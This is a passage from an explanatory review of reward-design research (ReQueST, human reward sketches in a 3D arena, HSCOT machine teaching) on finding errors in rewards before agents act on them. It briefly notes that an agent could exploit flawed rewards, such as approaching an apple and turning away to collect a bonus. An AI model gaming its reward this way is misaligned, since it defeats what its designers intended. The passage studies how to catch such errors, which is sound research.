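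Sampling 64 environments also limits what the tool can find. If one environment in a thousand exposes a particular fault, the chance that the candidates include such an environment is only 6% in a given round and 44% over nine rounds. Even if they do, the tool may select a different one.

The method also cannot propose situations outside the collection it searches. For the delivery robot, a generator trained on maps of paved streets would never propose a lawn. The researchers acknowledge that the method works best when the collection covers everything the robot will meet in deployment, and that obtaining a realistic collection is an open problem.

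Even with unlimited computation, mistakes shared by every particle would stay hidden, as they do in multitask inverse reward design, which is an even more worrying gap. If every particle sends the delivery robot past the child's sandpit at full speed, the sandpit is worth 0 bits. He and Dragan do not guarantee that their tool will find a given failure, and they list formal analysis as future work.

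### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that searches more broadly. It generates hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A neural network learns a reward from the labels, so the method doesn't need a designed reward to start with.

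To invent plausible behaviour, ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recorded trajectories. It then looks for the trajectory τ that maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, so a larger λ keeps the invention closer to reality. J is one of four goals, and the system creates a separate trajectory for each:

- **Uncertainty:** behaviour on which an ensemble of four reward networks disagrees most.
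- **High reward:** behaviour that the current reward rates as excellent, in case it is wrong.
- **Low reward:** behaviour that the current reward rates as terrible, which supplies examples of danger that would otherwise be rare.
- **Novelty:** behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

The high-reward search can find a mistake that all the plausible rewards share, because it doesn't require the networks' predictions to differ. For the delivery robot, it would look for the best-scoring trip in any neighbourhood the model can generate, and that trip might well go past the sandpit at full speed. The same search would work with a handwritten reward, although Reddy and colleagues applied it only to learned ones.

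In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal region on a two-dimensional map and avoid a trap. The initial demonstrations started in the lower left and moved up and to the right into the goal, so the learned reward kept increasing in that direction, even beyond the goal. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

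ReQueST recognised every unsafe state in this task, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Two baseline methods, which could get feedback only on states they reached in training, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The researchers deliberately made this task hard for the comparison methods. The agent started far from the trap in training and next to it in testing, while ReQueST could query the user about any point on the map. When the agent started in the same place in both, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse. Its advantage comes from querying the user about situations the agent doesn't reach in training.

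The best degree of realism also varied. On the map, ReQueST had to request labels for points that the agent couldn't reach in one move. In a car-racing game with only images as input, it worked best when limited strictly to behaviour that was possible under its model, because unrealistic images were hard for people to interpret and therefore hard to label usefully.

Removing the uncertainty search hurt results most on the map, while removing the low-reward search hurt them most in the racing game. Removing only the high-reward search did not change the final result on the map, so the only evidence that it helped there is one corrected error.

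### Human judgements of imagined scenes

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a neural network could learn to generate realistic video of it. A contractor then watched short generated clips and drew a curve for each to show how good the situation was from moment to moment. These reward sketches took ten hours in total. After the first 500 sketches, the system created 200 clips that scored especially high or low under its current reward, to expose errors in the reward that an agent might exploit.

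In the version with the cliff edge, the process involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining events were falls by the contractors as they explored. The trained agent collected two of the three apples on average.

The contractors drew higher rewards as the agent approached an apple, so under the sketches alone, the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this with a handwritten bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which usually meant that the agent had just eaten the apple. This designer's formula corrected a reward learned from people, but an agent might exploit it by approaching an apple and quickly turning away.

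### Choosing environments and kinds of feedback together

A designer can answer any number of questions about one environment and still leave a linear reward uncertain, as Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*.

Every comparison of two trajectories tests the weights in one direction, given by the difference between the trajectories' features. Suppose that a second environment offers a direction that no combination of differences in the first can produce. Then there is a change u to the true weights that alters no comparison in the first environment:

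u · [φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)] = 0 for every pair of trajectories there

Adding enough of u reverses a comparison in the second environment. For example, if the first environment is a paved street and the second is a garden, u is the weight on grass.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it a person will give. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward the most, because a person can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. With only five pieces of feedback in an example grid, demonstrations did best, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. Emergency stops narrowed down the reward the least in both cases, because each one compares a trajectory only with halting partway through it.

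The HSCOT algorithm first lists every constraint that feedback in the training environments could place on the weights. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested it on 50 small grids and 50 lava grids, holding out a fifth of each for evaluation. The table shows how many environments it needed on average:

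| Feedback | Small grids | Lava grids |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 12.0 |

Rewards learned from this feedback had zero regret on the held-out small grids and almost none on the lava grids. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback had substantially more regret.

HSCOT couldn't run as it stands on a real design problem, because it assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. A designer who knew the true reward could just write it down. The results are more useful as a target, because they suggest that a handful of well-chosen environments could be enough if a tool could find them without being given the true reward. Using He and Dragan's posterior is one way to try to find them.

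### The work left for the person

The tools ask for quite different things:

| Method | What the person sees | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | Behaviour under several rewards in one environment | A choice of reward, or values for a few weights |
| He and Dragan | The current reward at work in a new environment | A revised reward |
| Reddy and colleagues | Imagined behaviour | A label for every step |
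| Larian and colleagues | Selected environments | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or stops, all without error |

Revising a reward demands more of a person than comparing trajectories or demonstrating the task, because the designer has to notice that something is wrong, work out which weights caused it, and find better ones. Related methods also search over environments but ask for these easier kinds of feedback. *CRED* (2026) searches for an environment together with trajectories that would be best under different plausible rewards, then asks the person only which trajectory they prefer. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses environments in which an expert demonstrates the task, and reports that this makes the learned reward more robust to changes in how the environment works.

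All of these methods depend on the person recognising bad behaviour when they see it. In the small rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters largely agreed on whether a simulated robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83), but agreed much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Video also hides some faults, such as excessive force. The researchers recommend also giving AI models that judge such videos measurements the video doesn't show, such as velocity. A designer reviewing a proposed edge case would need these measurements too, because without them she might approve the bad behaviour that the tool had found.
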